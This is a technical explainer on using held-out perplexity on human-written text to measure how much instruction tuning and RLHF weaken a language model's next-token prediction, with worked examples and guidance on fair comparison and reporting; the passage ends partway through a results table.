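# Held-out perplexity on human-written text as a test of what tuned language models still predict

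## Perplexity, next-token prediction and tuning

Perplexity measures how well a language model predicts text. The model assigns a probability to every possible next word or word fragment. Perplexity combines the probabilities it gave to the ones that actually came next into one number, which is lower when the predictions are better. Jurafsky and Martin (2025), in *Speech and Language Processing*, credit the term to Fred Jelinek's speech recognition group at IBM, and researchers still use the measure for large neural models.

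Developers build a chatbot in two phases. They first train a base model to predict text from a very large corpus, then train it further to follow instructions, please its users and solve problems. The result is a tuned model. Predicting ordinary writing is not a goal of the second phase, which may damage that ability. Testers can check for this damage by comparing the two models' perplexity on held-out text, which neither model saw in training.

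### From predicting text to answering requests

Language models work on tokens, which are words or fragments of words from a fixed list. Given the opening "The water of Walden Pond is so beautifully", an example from Jurafsky and Martin, a model spreads a total probability of 1 over its whole list. A good model puts much of it on "blue", "green" or "clear" and almost none on "refrigerator". The probability of a longer text follows by multiplication, since each token has a probability given everything before it:

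P(w₁ … w_N) = P(w₁) × P(w₂ | w₁) × … × P(w_N | w₁ … w_{N−1})

Pretraining adjusts a model's parameters over an enormous number of passages so that the token that actually came next gets a higher probability. The resulting base model is good at continuing documents. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert (2025) prompted the base version of Llama 3.1 405B with "The president of the united states in 2006 was". It produced "George W. Bush" and continued with text about the governor of Florida, an executive order on faith-based organizations and the 2009 calendar. Tülu 3 405B, a tuned version of the same model, produced Bush's name and the dates of his two terms, then stopped.

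A base model can fail to follow a request. Asked to explain the moon landing to a six-year-old, an early GPT model produced a similar request about the theory of gravity. This is a plausible prediction, because a document that contains one such prompt may well be a list of them. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) attribute the problem to the training objective, because predicting the next token of a webpage is a different task from following a user's instructions. Later tuning followed the pattern of their InstructGPT models.

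Instruction tuning, also called supervised fine-tuning, continues training with the same next-token objective on example requests paired with good answers. The datasets are tiny compared with a pretraining corpus; Ouyang and colleagues used about 13,000 training prompts. Their model's prediction loss on validation examples stopped improving after the first pass through the data, but they made 16 passes because further training still raised both the reward model's scores and people's ratings of the answers.

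Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains without a reference text. People rank several answers to the same request, and developers fit a second model, the reward model, to predict those rankings. The language model then generates answers, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm makes high-scoring answers more probable. The reward model scores each answer as a whole, so no particular token counts as correct. Jurafsky and Martin warn in their chapter on tuning that this process, left unchecked, would typically make the model lose what it learned in pretraining. Developers therefore reduce the score by a penalty that grows as the model moves away from its starting point. Ouyang and colleagues also mixed ordinary pretraining text into the reinforcement learning to repair drops in performance they had seen on public language benchmarks.

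Reinforcement learning on checkable answers replaces the reward model with a test. *Tulu 3* (2024) named this method "reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards" and applied it after preference tuning, on mathematics problems and on instructions where a program can check whether the model complied. The reward depends on whether the answer passes, regardless of whether a person would have phrased it that way.

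### Loss and perplexity by hand

In the example below, each word of the sentence "The kettle boiled over" is one token, and the probabilities are invented powers of two to keep the arithmetic easy. A token's surprisal in bits is the negative base-2 logarithm of its probability, so a token with probability 1/8 has a surprisal of 3 bits. The first word also has a probability, given only that a text is starting.

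| Token | Base model: probability | Base model: bits | Tuned model: probability | Tuned model: bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The | 1/8 | 3 | 1/16 | 4 |
| kettle | 1/512 | 9 | 1/1024 | 10 |
| boiled | 1/8 | 3 | 1/4 | 2 |
| over | 1/2 | 1 | 1/4 | 2 |
| Total | 1/65,536 | 16 | 1/262,144 | 18 |

The loss is the average cost per token:

loss = −(1/N) × Σ log P(wᵢ | w₁ … wᵢ₋₁)

That comes to 16/4 = 4 bits for the base model and 18/4 = 4.5 bits for the tuned one. Most software uses natural logarithms and reports the loss in nats; one bit is about 0.693 nats, so the same losses are 2.77 and 3.12 nats. Perplexity is the exponential of the loss, with the base that matches the logarithm:

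perplexity = 2^(loss in bits) = e^(loss in nats)

The base model's perplexity is 2⁴ = 16 and the tuned model's is 2^4.5, or about 22.6. The base model's perplexity can also be calculated from the probability it gave the sentence, 1/65,536. The inverse is 65,536, and its fourth root, taken because the sentence has four tokens, is also 16. On average, the base model did as well as someone choosing among 16 equally likely tokens at each step.

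Because perplexity is read as a number of equally likely words, it can be lower than the number of words a model allows. In an example from Jurafsky and Martin, a toy language has three words, red, green and blue, and the test text is "red red red red blue". A model that gives each word a probability of one third has a perplexity of exactly 3. A model that gives red a probability of 0.8 and the others 0.1 each has a perplexity of 1.89, though it still allows all three words. Jurafsky and Martin also trained three simple models on 38 million words of the *Wall Street Journal* and tested them on another 1.5 million. A model that used only the frequency of each word had a perplexity of 962. Taking the previous word into account reduced it to 170, and taking the previous two into account reduced it to 109.

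The loss gap is the tuned model's loss minus the base model's loss on the same text. For the kettle sentence, the gap is half a bit (0.35 nats) per token, so the tuned model's perplexity is 1.41 times the base model's. Per-token figures are comparable only when both models split text into the same tokens. When they don't, testers convert the loss into bits per byte.

### Why the unknown floor cancels

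No model can reach a loss of zero on human writing, because people could often have written something else. The quantity that describes this remaining uncertainty is entropy. If p(x) is the probability that people write token x in a given context, the entropy of the next token is

H(p) = −Σ p(x) log p(x)

Entropy is the lowest average number of bits per outcome that any predictor or code can achieve. Jurafsky and Martin illustrate this with a borrowed example of a horse race. If a gambler is equally likely to bet on any of eight horses, a message naming the horse needs 3 bits. If half of the bets are on one horse, 1/4 on the second, 1/8 on the third, 1/16 on the fourth and 1/64 on each of the other four, a code with shorter messages for the favourites needs only 2 bits on average.

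A model does not have p. It has its own distribution, q, and its expected loss is −Σ p(x) log q(x): human writing determines how often each token turns up, and the model determines what each one costs. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures the extra cost of using q when the truth is p:

KL(p‖q) = Σ p(x) log [p(x) / q(x)]

It is never negative, and it is zero only if q equals p. Since log q(x) = log p(x) − log [p(x)/q(x)], the expected loss splits into two parts:

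−Σ p(x) log q(x) = H(p) + KL(p‖q)

The first part comes from the text and the second from the model's errors. The same split holds for a whole text if one averages over the contexts that occur in human writing.

Suppose that letters opening with "Dear" continue with "Sir" half of the time and "Madam" the other half. The entropy of that choice is 1 bit. A base model that gives "Sir" a probability of 0.8 and "Madam" 0.2 has an expected loss of 1.32 bits, so its KL divergence is 0.32 bits. A tuned model that gives them 0.9 and 0.1 has a loss of 1.74 bits and a divergence of 0.74 bits. KL divergence is not symmetric. Swapping the two distributions, so that the average is over the tuned model's choices, gives 0.53 bits. This matters for tuning because the usual RLHF penalty averages over answers that the tuned model writes, while a test on held-out text averages over what people wrote.

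Now subtract one loss from the other:

loss gap = [H(p) + KL(p‖q_tuned)] − [H(p) + KL(p‖q_base)] = KL(p‖q_tuned) − KL(p‖q_base)

The entropy cancels in the subtraction. In the letters example the gap is 1.74 − 1.32 = 0.42 bits, and removing the entropy from both figures first gives the same result, 0.74 − 0.32 = 0.42. A tester does not have to estimate p, because the gap on an actual text is the average of log [q_base(wᵢ) / q_tuned(wᵢ)] over the tokens, and both models output those probabilities. For the kettle sentence the four terms are +1, +1, −1 and +1 bits, which average 0.5 bits.

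This makes comparing two models much safer than interpreting a single score. A loss of 1.74 bits could come from a poor model of predictable text or a nearly perfect model of unpredictable text. In a post proposing perplexity as a yardstick shared between laboratories, OpenAI lists an "unknown floor" among the difficulties, because nobody knows the inherent entropy of the data. That uncertainty affects the interpretation of the loss curves that laboratories publish, but not the gap between a base model and its tuned version on the same text. Jurafsky and Martin point out that a long sample can be used to measure a language's entropy only if the language's statistics stay constant over time, which they do not in natural language. Subtracting one model's loss from the other's doesn't require that assumption, but a tester who wants to generalize from a sample still has to choose a representative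 one.

The entropy of the text cancels in the loss gap between two models, and therefore in the ratio of their perplexities, but not in the difference. A loss gap of half a bit per token raises a perplexity of 16 to 22.6 and a perplexity of 100 to 141. These are rises of 6.6 and 41 points for the same average decline in predictive accuracy per token. Researchers should therefore report a rise in perplexity as a ratio or percentage, or report the loss gap itself.

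The gap between the two models still depends on the text. Suppose a random digit follows each "Dear Sir" or "Dear Madam", and both models give every digit a probability of one in ten. The digit adds 3.32 bits to each model's total, so the total gap stays at 0.42 bits. But the average is now over two tokens, so the gap per token falls to 0.21 bits. Adding tokens to which both models give the same probability therefore lowers the average gap, even though the models differ just as much on the other tokens.

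### Why keep a predictor

Most chatbot users don't need a model that predicts newspaper articles. Ouyang and colleagues found that people preferred answers from a tuned model with 1.3 billion parameters to those from the base GPT-3, which had 175 billion. If a tuned model is meant only to answer requests, its developers may reasonably accept a higher loss than the base model's on novels or news as a side effect.

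Other uses depend on the probabilities themselves. Word prediction helps people who cannot speak to choose words from a menu with their eyes, and it helps speech recognizers to decide between phrases that sound alike. In *Conditioning Predictive Models*, Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues (2023) describe a more ambitious use. They treat a pretrained model as a predictor of what a "camera" would record, where the camera is the whole process that turns events in the world into training text. A prompt then works as a condition, and the model predicts what text is likely to follow given that the prompt exists. One could condition on a researcher starting a project and ask for a document from a year later. To predict that document well, the model has to infer what the researcher did during that year.

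They argue for this approach on safety grounds. They think people can steer a predictor toward many different goals by choosing its conditions, and that prediction is a simple enough objective that training is more likely to produce a model that really pursues it. The main danger they see is that the model might predict the output of a malign AI system when the user wanted a human's. To reduce this risk, they favour conditioning the model carefully so that a human is the likely author of the text.

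All of this requires probabilities that still match what people write, because a conditional prediction is only as good as the model's learned associations between circumstances and the text they usually produce. Hubinger and colleagues give an example about Hubinger himself. If the prompt states that he has left the San Francisco Bay Area, a model with little information about him might infer that he wanted to go home to his family. A model that has learned he grew up there might infer that there had been an earthquake. Tuning could spoil such inferences without erasing any facts, by moving probability toward the kinds of sentences that raters reward. A user who asked for a researcher's likely text would then get an assistant's typical answer.

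They leave open whether a tuned model still counts as a predictor. They allow that fine-tuning, including reinforcement learning with a KL penalty, can be another way of conditioning the base model, in which case the tuned model still predicts, but for a narrower kind of document. They are less sure that this describes RLHF. A loss gap alone doesn't answer the question, because a model conditioned on one kind of document would also do worse on the rest.

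In *Predicting vs. Acting*, Li, Shi and colleagues (2024) compared base versions of Llama 2 and OLMo, two families of openly available models, with RLHF versions of each on nine collections of text. The RLHF versions predicted consistently worse, even on the kind of chat data that tuning is supposed to suit. Li and colleagues suspect a fundamental conflict between writing and predicting, because a model that writes a long, coherent answer benefits from making its own next steps predictable, while a good predictor has to preserve the uncertainty in what other people will write.

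A tester needs to know where the loss gap falls as well as how large it is. In the kettle sentence, the tuned model did better on "boiled" and worse on the other three words, which the average of half a bit conceals. Over a real test set, the gap may sit in certain kinds of text or in a small share of the tokens. Two models can also differ from human writing in different directions but by the same amount, and then there is no gap. And because people wrote all of the test text, the score gives no direct evidence of what either model would write on its own.

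## Setting up a fair comparison between a base model and its tuned version

The loss gap measures the effect of tuning only if nothing else differs between the two scores. Using the wrong parent model, testing on memorized text or adding an extra label at the start of the input also changes the loss, and a tester can't identify the cause from the gap alone. *Paloma* (Magnusson, Bhagia and colleagues, 2023) sets out guidelines for measuring perplexity fairly and provides a benchmark that follows them. It was designed to compare base models with different training data, so a tester has to adapt some of the steps to compare a base model with its tuned version.

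### Finding the parent checkpoint

The base model in the comparison should be the checkpoint, or saved copy of the parameters, from which tuning started. Developers usually name it in their documentation. A shared family name and size aren't enough to identify it, because developers may release several base versions under similar names or continue pretraining before tuning. If both sets of parameters are public, a tester can also check the match by subtracting one set from the other. Tuning usually changes the parameters only slightly, so a tuned model should be much closer to its starting checkpoint than to any separately trained model.

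In *LLMs Exhibit Significantly Lower Uncertainty in Creative Writing Than Professional Writers*, Sui (2026) paired base models from six families with their instruction-tuned versions. Sui added a reasoning model only where the developer had released exactly matching base, instruction-tuned and reasoning versions. Li and colleagues' comparison included two tuned versions of Llama 2, Meta's chat version and Tulu 2 from other researchers. Both started from the same base model, so any difference between their loss gaps comes from the tuning recipes.

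The tuned checkpoint also needs an exact description, because tuning has several stages. In *BEHAVIORBOX*, Tjuatja and Neubig (2025) used the OLMo 2 version trained with direct preference optimization (DPO), which learns from pairs of better and worse answers without a separate reward model. Their figures therefore don't cover any reinforcement learning after that stage. If a developer has released a checkpoint from every stage, a tester can score them all to see how much each stage contributed to the total damage.

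The base model may already have had some tuning. Developers can mix example requests and answers into the last part of pretraining and still release the result as a base model. OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence* acknowledges that algorithmic progress can "blur the distinction between training phases". Text from other chatbots can also enter pretraining. *Benchmark of stylistic variation in LLM-generated texts* (2025) describes davinci-002, an old OpenAI base model, as the last one without synthetic data from earlier language models.

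Suppose a developer adds instruction data late in pretraining. Just before that, the model has a loss of 2.00 nats per token on a set of novels. The loss is 2.06 when the base model is released and 2.20 after tuning. A tester who has only the released models will measure a gap of 0.14, but the loss has risen by 0.20 since the instruction data was added. The gap can also be too large, because the released base model may predict novels better than the earlier checkpoint did if the last part of pretraining also included many good novels. Testers should use a checkpoint from before the instruction data was added if one is public. Otherwise, they can only say that they measured the effect of everything that came after the base model's release.

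The loss curves that laboratories publish can't replace this comparison because they cover only the base model. Kaplan (2026) published Anthropic's curve in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* and stressed that pretraining loss doesn't depend on the later reinforcement learning.

### Choosing texts

The test text must be written by people and must not appear in either model's training data. Old text is often in the training data, and recent web text may be machine-generated.

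A model that has memorized a passage predicts it almost perfectly. Lee and colleagues, cited by Magnusson and colleagues, found that near-duplicates in the training data lowered perplexity on test documents by several points. If tuning weakens exact recall, the base model benefits more from memorized text than its tuned version does, even though both share the same pretraining. For example, the base model's loss on a memorized speech might be 0.1 nats per token and the tuned model's 0.6, a gap of 0.5, while the gap on an unfamiliar speech is only 0.2. A tester who used the memorized speech would mistake weaker recall for a general loss of predictive ability.

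Magnusson and colleagues cleaned test text out of the training data for six models they trained themselves. They searched the training corpora for paragraphs of the test text with a Bloom filter, a compact index that sometimes gives a false match but never misses an exact one, and removed every document with a match. They ignored paragraphs with fewer than 13 words and punctuation marks in total, because short strings often match by chance. This removed between 0.002% and 2.753% of the documents, depending on the corpus. They didn't attempt it for computer code, whose lines are short and often repeated.

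Someone testing a finished model can't change its training data, but if that data is public, they can search it for the test documents and drop any that match. Exact matching still misses lightly edited copies. It also disproportionately removes long and often-quoted documents, such as Martin Luther King's "I Have a Dream" speech, so the remaining sample leans toward less famous writing.

If the training corpus is secret, the main way to avoid testing on training text is to use text newer than both models' data, including the tuning data, which is often more recent than the pretraining data. Li and colleagues included BBC news and scientific papers published after the developers had built the models. A new page can reprint an old text, so testers should also search for a few distinctive sentences from each document to find earlier copies. Tjuatja and Neubig drew about 80 million words from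 Dolma, a public corpus that developers had used to train OLMo models, so testers shouldn't treat such text as held-out for an OLMo model without checking for overlap.

Recent text has a different problem, because an AI system may have written or edited it. In *Voice Under Revision* (2026), three AI systems rewrote people's personal narratives. The originals had a perplexity of 22.8 under GPT-2, an early base model. The rewrites had perplexities of 17.7 for GPT-5.4, 20.7 for Claude Sonnet and 21.8 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. GPT-2 did none of the rewriting, so the texts had become more predictable in general, not only to the model that rewrote them.

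That experiment doesn't establish whether the base or the tuned model gains more from such text, but other evidence suggests that the tuned model does. *Role-Aware Artificial Intelligence Across Augmentation and Automation in Human-Machine Symbiosis* (2026) used the same model to write and score texts. Human writing generally had the highest perplexity, text that came mostly from the model often had the lowest, and human text that the model had modified lay in between. Li and colleagues found that this preference for a model's own output is stronger in tuned models than in base models. A web page in the style of a chatbot is therefore likely to favor the tuned model. If the tuned model's loss is 0.2 nats per token higher than the base model's on human text but 0.1 lower on AI text, and a fifth of the tokens are AI text, the average gap is 0.8 × 0.2 − 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.14, which understates the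 gap on human text by almost a third.

AI detectors are a poor way to remove machine-written text from the sample. Detectors that treat low perplexity as a sign of machine writing will also discard the most predictable human writing, which changes the quantity the test is supposed to measure. It is better to know where each document came from. Sui used short stories that *The New Yorker* published between 2010 and 2019, before chatbots could have written them. All the models are newer than the stories, however, so they could still have memorized them. Sui argues that this is less likely for professional fiction than for stories from public websites, but magazine stories circulate too, and an overlap check would be stronger evidence. Sui's other collection, *Tell-Me-A-Story*, came from workshops with skilled writers, so its authorship is known.

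The best test documents have known authors and stayed unpublished until after both models' training data ended. Newly commissioned essays would qualify, as would letters that an archive has just digitized. Private text can also work. For example, OpenAI measures its models' loss on its internal codebase, which public web crawls don't contain. However, outsiders can't inspect the data or repeat the measurement, and code isn't ordinary writing.

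A tester should then divide the text into named domains. *Paloma* contains about 124 million tokens from 16 sources, which Magnusson and colleagues split into 546 domains using existing labels such as an academic field, a Reddit forum or a programming language. They found that a good score in one domain doesn't guarantee a good score in another. One of their models had a perplexity of 14 on academic papers from one source and 391,171 on papers from another. The subjects overlapped, but the text from the second source still contained large amounts of LaTeX, the code scientists use to typeset formulas. A label such as "science" is therefore not enough, so testers also need to state how they extracted and cleaned the text.

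Document length also affects perplexity. In *Paloma*, short posts from the social network Gab had higher perplexity than long threads from the message board 4chan. Magnusson and colleagues attribute the difference mainly to the amount of context before each token, not to the content. A tester who finds a larger loss gap on forum posts than on novels should compare passages of equal length before attributing the difference to genre.

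The benchmark's text has been public since 2023, and only the six models trained for the benchmark had that text removed from their training data. A newer model may have trained on it, so it is safer to copy the benchmark's division into domains and collect fresh documents.

### Tokens, words or bytes

The size of a rise in perplexity depends on the unit. Take a text of 1,000 words, 1,300 tokens and 5,600 bytes that costs the base model 2,600 nats in total and the tuned model 2,860. The total gap is 260 nats. Dividing by each count gives the following:

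| Unit | Base loss | Tuned loss | Loss gap | Perplexity | Rise in perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token | 2.00 nats | 2.20 nats | 0.20 nats | 7.39 to 9.03 | 22% |
| Word | 2.60 nats | 2.86 nats | 0.26 nats | 13.5 to 17.5 | 30% |
| Byte | 0.670 bits | 0.737 bits | 0.067 bits | 1.59 to 1.67 | 5% |

All three rows come from the same predictions. The ratio of the perplexities is e^(total gap in nats / number of units), so a larger unit gives a larger percentage because the gap is divided by fewer units.

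Researchers who use bytes normally report the loss in bits and don't exponentiate it:

bits per byte = total loss in nats / (number of bytes × ln 2)

This figure rises by 10% in the example, from 0.670 to 0.737. The loss per token and the loss per word also rise by 10%, because dividing both models' losses by the same count doesn't change their ratio. The same result can therefore be reported as a 22% or 30% rise in perplexity, or as a 10% rise in loss.

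Another weakness of a percentage rise in loss is that, unlike the loss gap, it depends on the entropy of the text. Adding random serial numbers that raise each model's total loss by 1,000 nats would reduce the percentage rise from 10% to 7%. Testers should therefore report the loss gap with its unit, here 0.20 nats per token or 0.067 bits per byte. If they also give the number of tokens, words and bytes, readers can convert between units.

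Loss per token is a fair measure when both models split the text identically. A tuned model usually keeps its parent's tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens, with perhaps a few added markers for its chat format. A tester can confirm this by running both tokenizers over the whole test set and comparing the results. If they differ, losses per token are not comparable, because a tokenizer with a larger vocabulary tends to produce fewer, longer tokens. A total loss of 2,600 nats is 2.00 per token over 1,300 tokens, but 2.17 over 1,200. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Zvi Mowshowitz raises this concern about OpenAI's published series, which may not correct for a change of tokenizer between GPT-4 and GPT-4o.

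Words are easier to picture, but the evaluator has to define them. Tjuatja and Neubig took word boundaries from another model's software, which counts commas and runs of spaces as words, and multiplied the probabilities of the tokens within each word. They found that perplexity per word rose 41% for the smallest Llama 2 model. At the 1.3 tokens per word in the example above, the rise would be about 30% per token.

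Bytes need no such definition, so Magnusson and colleagues recommend them when tokenizers differ. However, bits per byte don't compare well across languages, because a letter takes one byte in English and two or more in many other scripts. The usual calculation also leaves out the probability of other token sequences that could in principle produce the same text. Magnusson and colleagues cite measurements in which this error is typically below 0.5%.

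Perplexity scores can differ greatly depending on the text and the unit of measurement. In *Language Models Without a Trainable Input Embedding Table* (Bochkov, 2026), small models had perplexities of about 2.4 per token on held-out documents from their training mixture. The same kinds of model scored 75 to 81 per word on WikiText, a collection of Wikipedia articles. Bochkov warns against comparing the two sets of numbers. Even a common unit doesn't remove every effect of the tokenizer, because a limit of 1,024 tokens gives a model with longer tokens more text as context.

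### Raw text, chat template or instruction

A tester also has to decide what text, if any, to put around the document. The simplest choice is to give both models the raw text, which keeps their inputs identical and matches the base model's training. But most of the tuned model's recent training examples came inside a chat template, so part of the perplexity gap on raw text may come from the unfamiliar format.

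A document placed inside the template can go in either the user's turn or the assistant's turn. Many developers train only on the assistant's side of a conversation, so tuning may not have trained the model to predict text in the user's turn. In the assistant's turn, tuning has trained the model to predict helpful replies, and a page of a novel would be an unusual reply. The base model may not have been trained on the role labels, but leaving them out gives the two models different inputs.

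It helps to score each model in each format. Suppose the base model's loss is 2.00 nats per token on raw text and 2.04 inside the template, while the tuned model's is 2.20 and 2.12. The gap is 0.20 if both get raw text, 0.08 if both get the template, and 0.12 if each gets the format in which its loss is lowest. The 0.12 gap is the relevant one for a user who can choose the format, but the raw-text gap is the easiest for others to reproduce. A report that gives only one number should give the raw-text gap and label it as such.

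Testers can also give the tuned model an instruction to continue a document, followed by the document's opening, and score the rest of the document as the assistant's reply. For a fair comparison, the base model must get the same opening, and both scores must cover the same remaining tokens. The wording of the instruction also matters. Tjuatja and Neubig cite evidence that small changes in a prompt's format can drastically change a model's accuracy on many tasks. Testers should fix a few wordings in advance and publish the result for each, because picking the best result afterwards favours the tuned model.

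Whatever the format, only the document's own tokens should count toward the loss. A model trained with template markers in every example predicts them almost perfectly, so counting them lowers its average loss. If a 200-token post has a total loss of 400 nats, the average is 2.00 nats per token, but including 20 template tokens with almost no loss would reduce it to 1.82. The end-of-text marker needs the same care because the tuned model may use a different one from the base model.

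Many models are also designed for input that begins with a special start-of-text token. Magnusson and colleagues put one before each document. Without it, the model has nothing from which to predict the first word, so software usually leaves that word out of the score. Some tokenizers add the token automatically and some chat templates contain it, so a careless tester can insert it twice. This can change the score of a one-line post, though it hardly matters for a novel.

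Documents longer than the model's context window, the largest number of tokens it can process at once, have to be split. With a 2,500-token article and a 1,024-token window, separate windows would cover tokens 1 to 1,024, tokens 1,025 to 2,048, and the remainder, so the model would predict token 1,025 without seeing any earlier text. With overlapping windows, the second could start at token 513, and only its predictions for tokens 1,025 to 1,536 would count toward perplexity. Each of these tokens would have at least 512 tokens of context, but the evaluation would take roughly twice as much computation. Magnusson and colleagues chose separate windows for efficiency. Sui wanted to preserve the plot, so the model received the entire preceding story before each sentence, and Sui excluded stories of more than 4,096 tokens.

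Either method can be fair if both models get the same windows. Testers should not put several documents in one window, although this is common in training. Doing so lets a model use one document to predict the next, and Magnusson and colleagues found early signs that it makes scores vary less predictably with sample size.

Finally, the software must return the probability of every token in the text. Sui's software returned accurate values only for the 20 most probable tokens at each position. For any other token, Sui took the lowest log probability in that list and subtracted 2 nats. This estimate is too low for the token in 21st place, which may be nearly as probable as the one in 20th, and probably too high for the token in 10,000th. The error may differ between a base model and a tuned one, since tuning changes how probability is spread over the list. A loss gap should come from the full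 distribution, without adjusting the temperature (a setting that sharpens or flattens the probabilities) or removing unlikely tokens. Commercial interfaces often don't provide this, and Magnusson and colleagues add that measurements made through them may not remain reproducible.

### Averaging over tokens, documents and domains

If document i has nᵢ tokens and the tuned model's total loss on it is dᵢ nats higher than the base model's, there are two obvious ways to average over M documents:

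gap per token, pooled = Σ dᵢ / Σ nᵢ

gap per token, averaged by document = (1/M) × Σ (dᵢ / nᵢ)

The gap in loss between the base and tuned models can be averaged over all tokens or by document, and the two results can differ widely. Suppose the test set has one book of 10,000 tokens with a gap of 0.05 nats per token and ten posts of 100 tokens, each with a gap of 0.5. The book contributes 500 nats and the posts together contribute another 500. The pooled gap is 1,000/11,000 = 0.09 nats per token, while the average by document is 5.05/11 = 0.46. The pooled figure describes a typical token and the other a typical document, so the choice depends on which of these the tester wants to measure.

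Domains raise the same problem on a larger scale. In the invented case below, tuning makes a model worse at news and better at online conversation:

| Share of news | Share of conversation | Gap on news | Gap on conversation | Overall gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 10% | +0.30 | −0.10 | +0.26 |
| 50% | 50% | +0.30 | −0.10 | +0.10 |
| 25% | 75% | +0.30 | −0.10 | 0.00 |

With the last mixture, a tester would conclude that tuning had changed nothing. Real averages can also combine gains and losses. When Tjuatja and Neubig compared the Llama 2 base and chat models, the chat model was better on 17 of the 26 distinctive kinds of word and context that their method found, even though its overall perplexity was much worse.

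Magnusson and colleagues sample the same number of tokens from each domain so that rare kinds of text still affect the total. They also report an average that weights every domain equally, but they average perplexities, so an extreme value like 391,171 can dominate the result. Averaging the loss gaps before converting to a perplexity ratio limits this effect. No set of weights is neutral, so the report should give each domain's gap alongside any overall figure.

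Common words have a large influence on the average loss, even within a domain. Magnusson and colleagues found that about 5% of the entries in a model's vocabulary accounted for roughly half of the total loss because they occur so often. A tuned model could therefore become much worse at predicting rare names without changing the average much. Reporting the gap between the base and tuned models separately for common and rare tokens would reveal this.

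### Paired differences and their uncertainty

Some documents are far harder to predict than others, and this variation can drown the effect of tuning if a tester treats the two models' scores as separate samples. Both models score the same documents, so the tester should subtract first and then study the differences. Here are five invented documents of equal length, with losses in nats per token:

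| Document | Base | Tuned | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recipe | 1.60 | 1.75 | 0.15 |
| News report | 2.00 | 2.18 | 0.18 |
| Travel blog | 2.30 | 2.52 | 0.22 |
| Short story | 2.70 | 2.91 | 0.21 |
| Poem | 3.40 | 3.64 | 0.24 |
| Mean | 2.40 | 2.60 | 0.20 |

The losses range over almost 2 nats, but the paired differences all lie between 0.15 and 0.24. Treating the columns as unrelated samples gives the mean difference a standard error of about 0.45, so a gap of 0.20 looks like noise. Using the paired differences instead reduces the standard error to about 0.016.

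Bootstrapping gives an interval for the loss gap without assuming that the differences between the models follow a bell curve. From a test set of 400 documents, the tester draws 400 at random with replacement, so some appear several times and others not at all. The tester then recalculates the loss gap, keeping the two models' scores for each document together, and repeats this perhaps 10,000 times. The middle 95% of the results form the interval. If the overall figure uses fixed weights for the domains, the tester should draw separately within each domain.

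The confidence interval has to be computed by drawing whole documents rather than individual tokens. Tokens from one article share a subject and an author, and if the tuned model has trouble with an unusual name, it will have trouble every time the name appears. Treating 100,000 such tokens as independent makes the interval far too narrow. If many documents come from one writer or website, it is safer to draw all the documents from that source together.

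A tester should collect enough text that perplexity doesn't vary much from sample to sample. Magnusson and colleagues scored a small open model on 20 random samples of web text at each of several sizes, and found that perplexity varied steadily less between samples as the samples grew. They settled on at least 100,000 tokens for most domains and a million for most sources. A paired gap usually varies less than a single model's perplexity, so fewer tokens may be enough. But Magnusson and colleagues point out that 100,000 tokens of books may come from only a few dozen volumes. The interval for such a domain could still be wide.

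A test over many domains will produce some false alarms. If there were no real difference in any of 546 domains, about 27 of the 95% intervals would still exclude zero. Researchers should therefore retest a surprising domain on new documents before trying to explain the result.

The interval reflects only the uncertainty from the choice of documents. Repeating the tuning with a different random seed could give a somewhat different model and a different gap. Bochkov trained each version of a small model three times, and the best and worst runs of a version differed in perplexity by 4% to 5%. The two main versions differed by 3.3% on average, so Bochkov declined to call either one better. Li and colleagues say several tuning runs would be useful but were too expensive. Most testers have only one released tuned model, so their result applies to that model rather than to the tuning method in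 general.

### What a report must state

Researchers vary widely in how much of this they disclose. Bochkov gives the version of the scoring software and the context length, and states that the public benchmark runs used no start token or chat template. Li and colleagues list their nine collections of text but don't state the unit of their perplexities, the window length, or whether they used a start token or template. Readers therefore can't convert the size of the rise into another unit or repeat the measurement exactly.

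A usable result might read: "On 400 news articles published after both models' training data ended, given as raw text, the loss gap was 0.20 nats per token (95% interval 0.17 to 0.23), or 0.067 bits per byte." The rest of the report should include:

- the exact name and version of both checkpoints, the tuning stages between them, and any instruction data already in the base model's training
- the source, authorship and dates of the texts, how the testers cleaned them, and when each model's training data ended
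- the method used to look for overlap with the training data and for AI-written text, and how many documents it removed
- the number of documents, tokens, words and bytes in each domain
- the tokenizer, the unit and both models' losses, as well as the gap between them
- the complete input format, including any template or instruction and the position of the document within it
- the use of a start token, the window length and the overlap between windows
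- which tokens counted toward the score, the scoring software, and what happened to any missing probabilities
- the weights behind each average, and the loss gap for every domain
- the unit of resampling for the interval, and the number of separate tuning runs

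## How much perplexity rises, and on which kinds of text

Li and colleagues appear to have made the first systematic comparison of base and RLHF models as predictors of text. They used nine collections of text, which fall into four groups. The first resembles pretraining data and consists of Wikipedia, scientific papers and C4, a large collection of web pages. The second contains news and scientific papers that appeared after the developers built the models. The third is instruction data. The fourth is chat data from three sources, including two collections that Anthropic gathered to train a helpful and harmless assistant.

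Perplexity rose in all four groups, including chat data, and further training on each collection didn't close the gap. The rise on chat data counts against the idea that tuning simply moves a model's skill from documents to conversations. However, a language model wrote the assistant's side of Anthropic's conversations, so the chat result is only partly about human writing.

Li and colleagues plotted the increases but did not tabulate them, so the figures here come from other studies. On ordinary documents, the loss gap is roughly 0.2 to 0.33 nats per token for models with 7 to 14 billion parameters, and larger for smaller models. On people's turns in conversations, published gaps range from almost nothing to more than 2.5 nats. The rise therefore varies widely across kinds of text, and it also varies across kinds of words within a text. Nobody seems to have measured whether it changes over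 the course of a document.

### The rise on ordinary documents

Tjuatja and Neubig took 1,000 documents from each of six sources within Dolma: two collections of web pages, computer code, academic papers, Wikipedia and the old books of Project Gutenberg. The documents total about 80 million words, an average of some 13,000 each. Web pages are much shorter than that, so the books probably supply most of the words. The table gives their perplexities per word and the corresponding changes in loss, which are the logarithms of the perplexity ratios. For Llama 2, for example, the change is ln(13.911/9.856) = 0.34.

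| Model | Perplexity per word | Loss relative to the 7B base model (nats per word) |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 9.856 | |
| Llama 2 7B Chat | 13.911 | +0.34 |
| Llama 2 13B | 8.773 | −0.12 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 9.803 | |
| OLMo 2 7B DPO | 12.762 | +0.26 |
| OLMo 2 13B | 8.756 | −0.11 |

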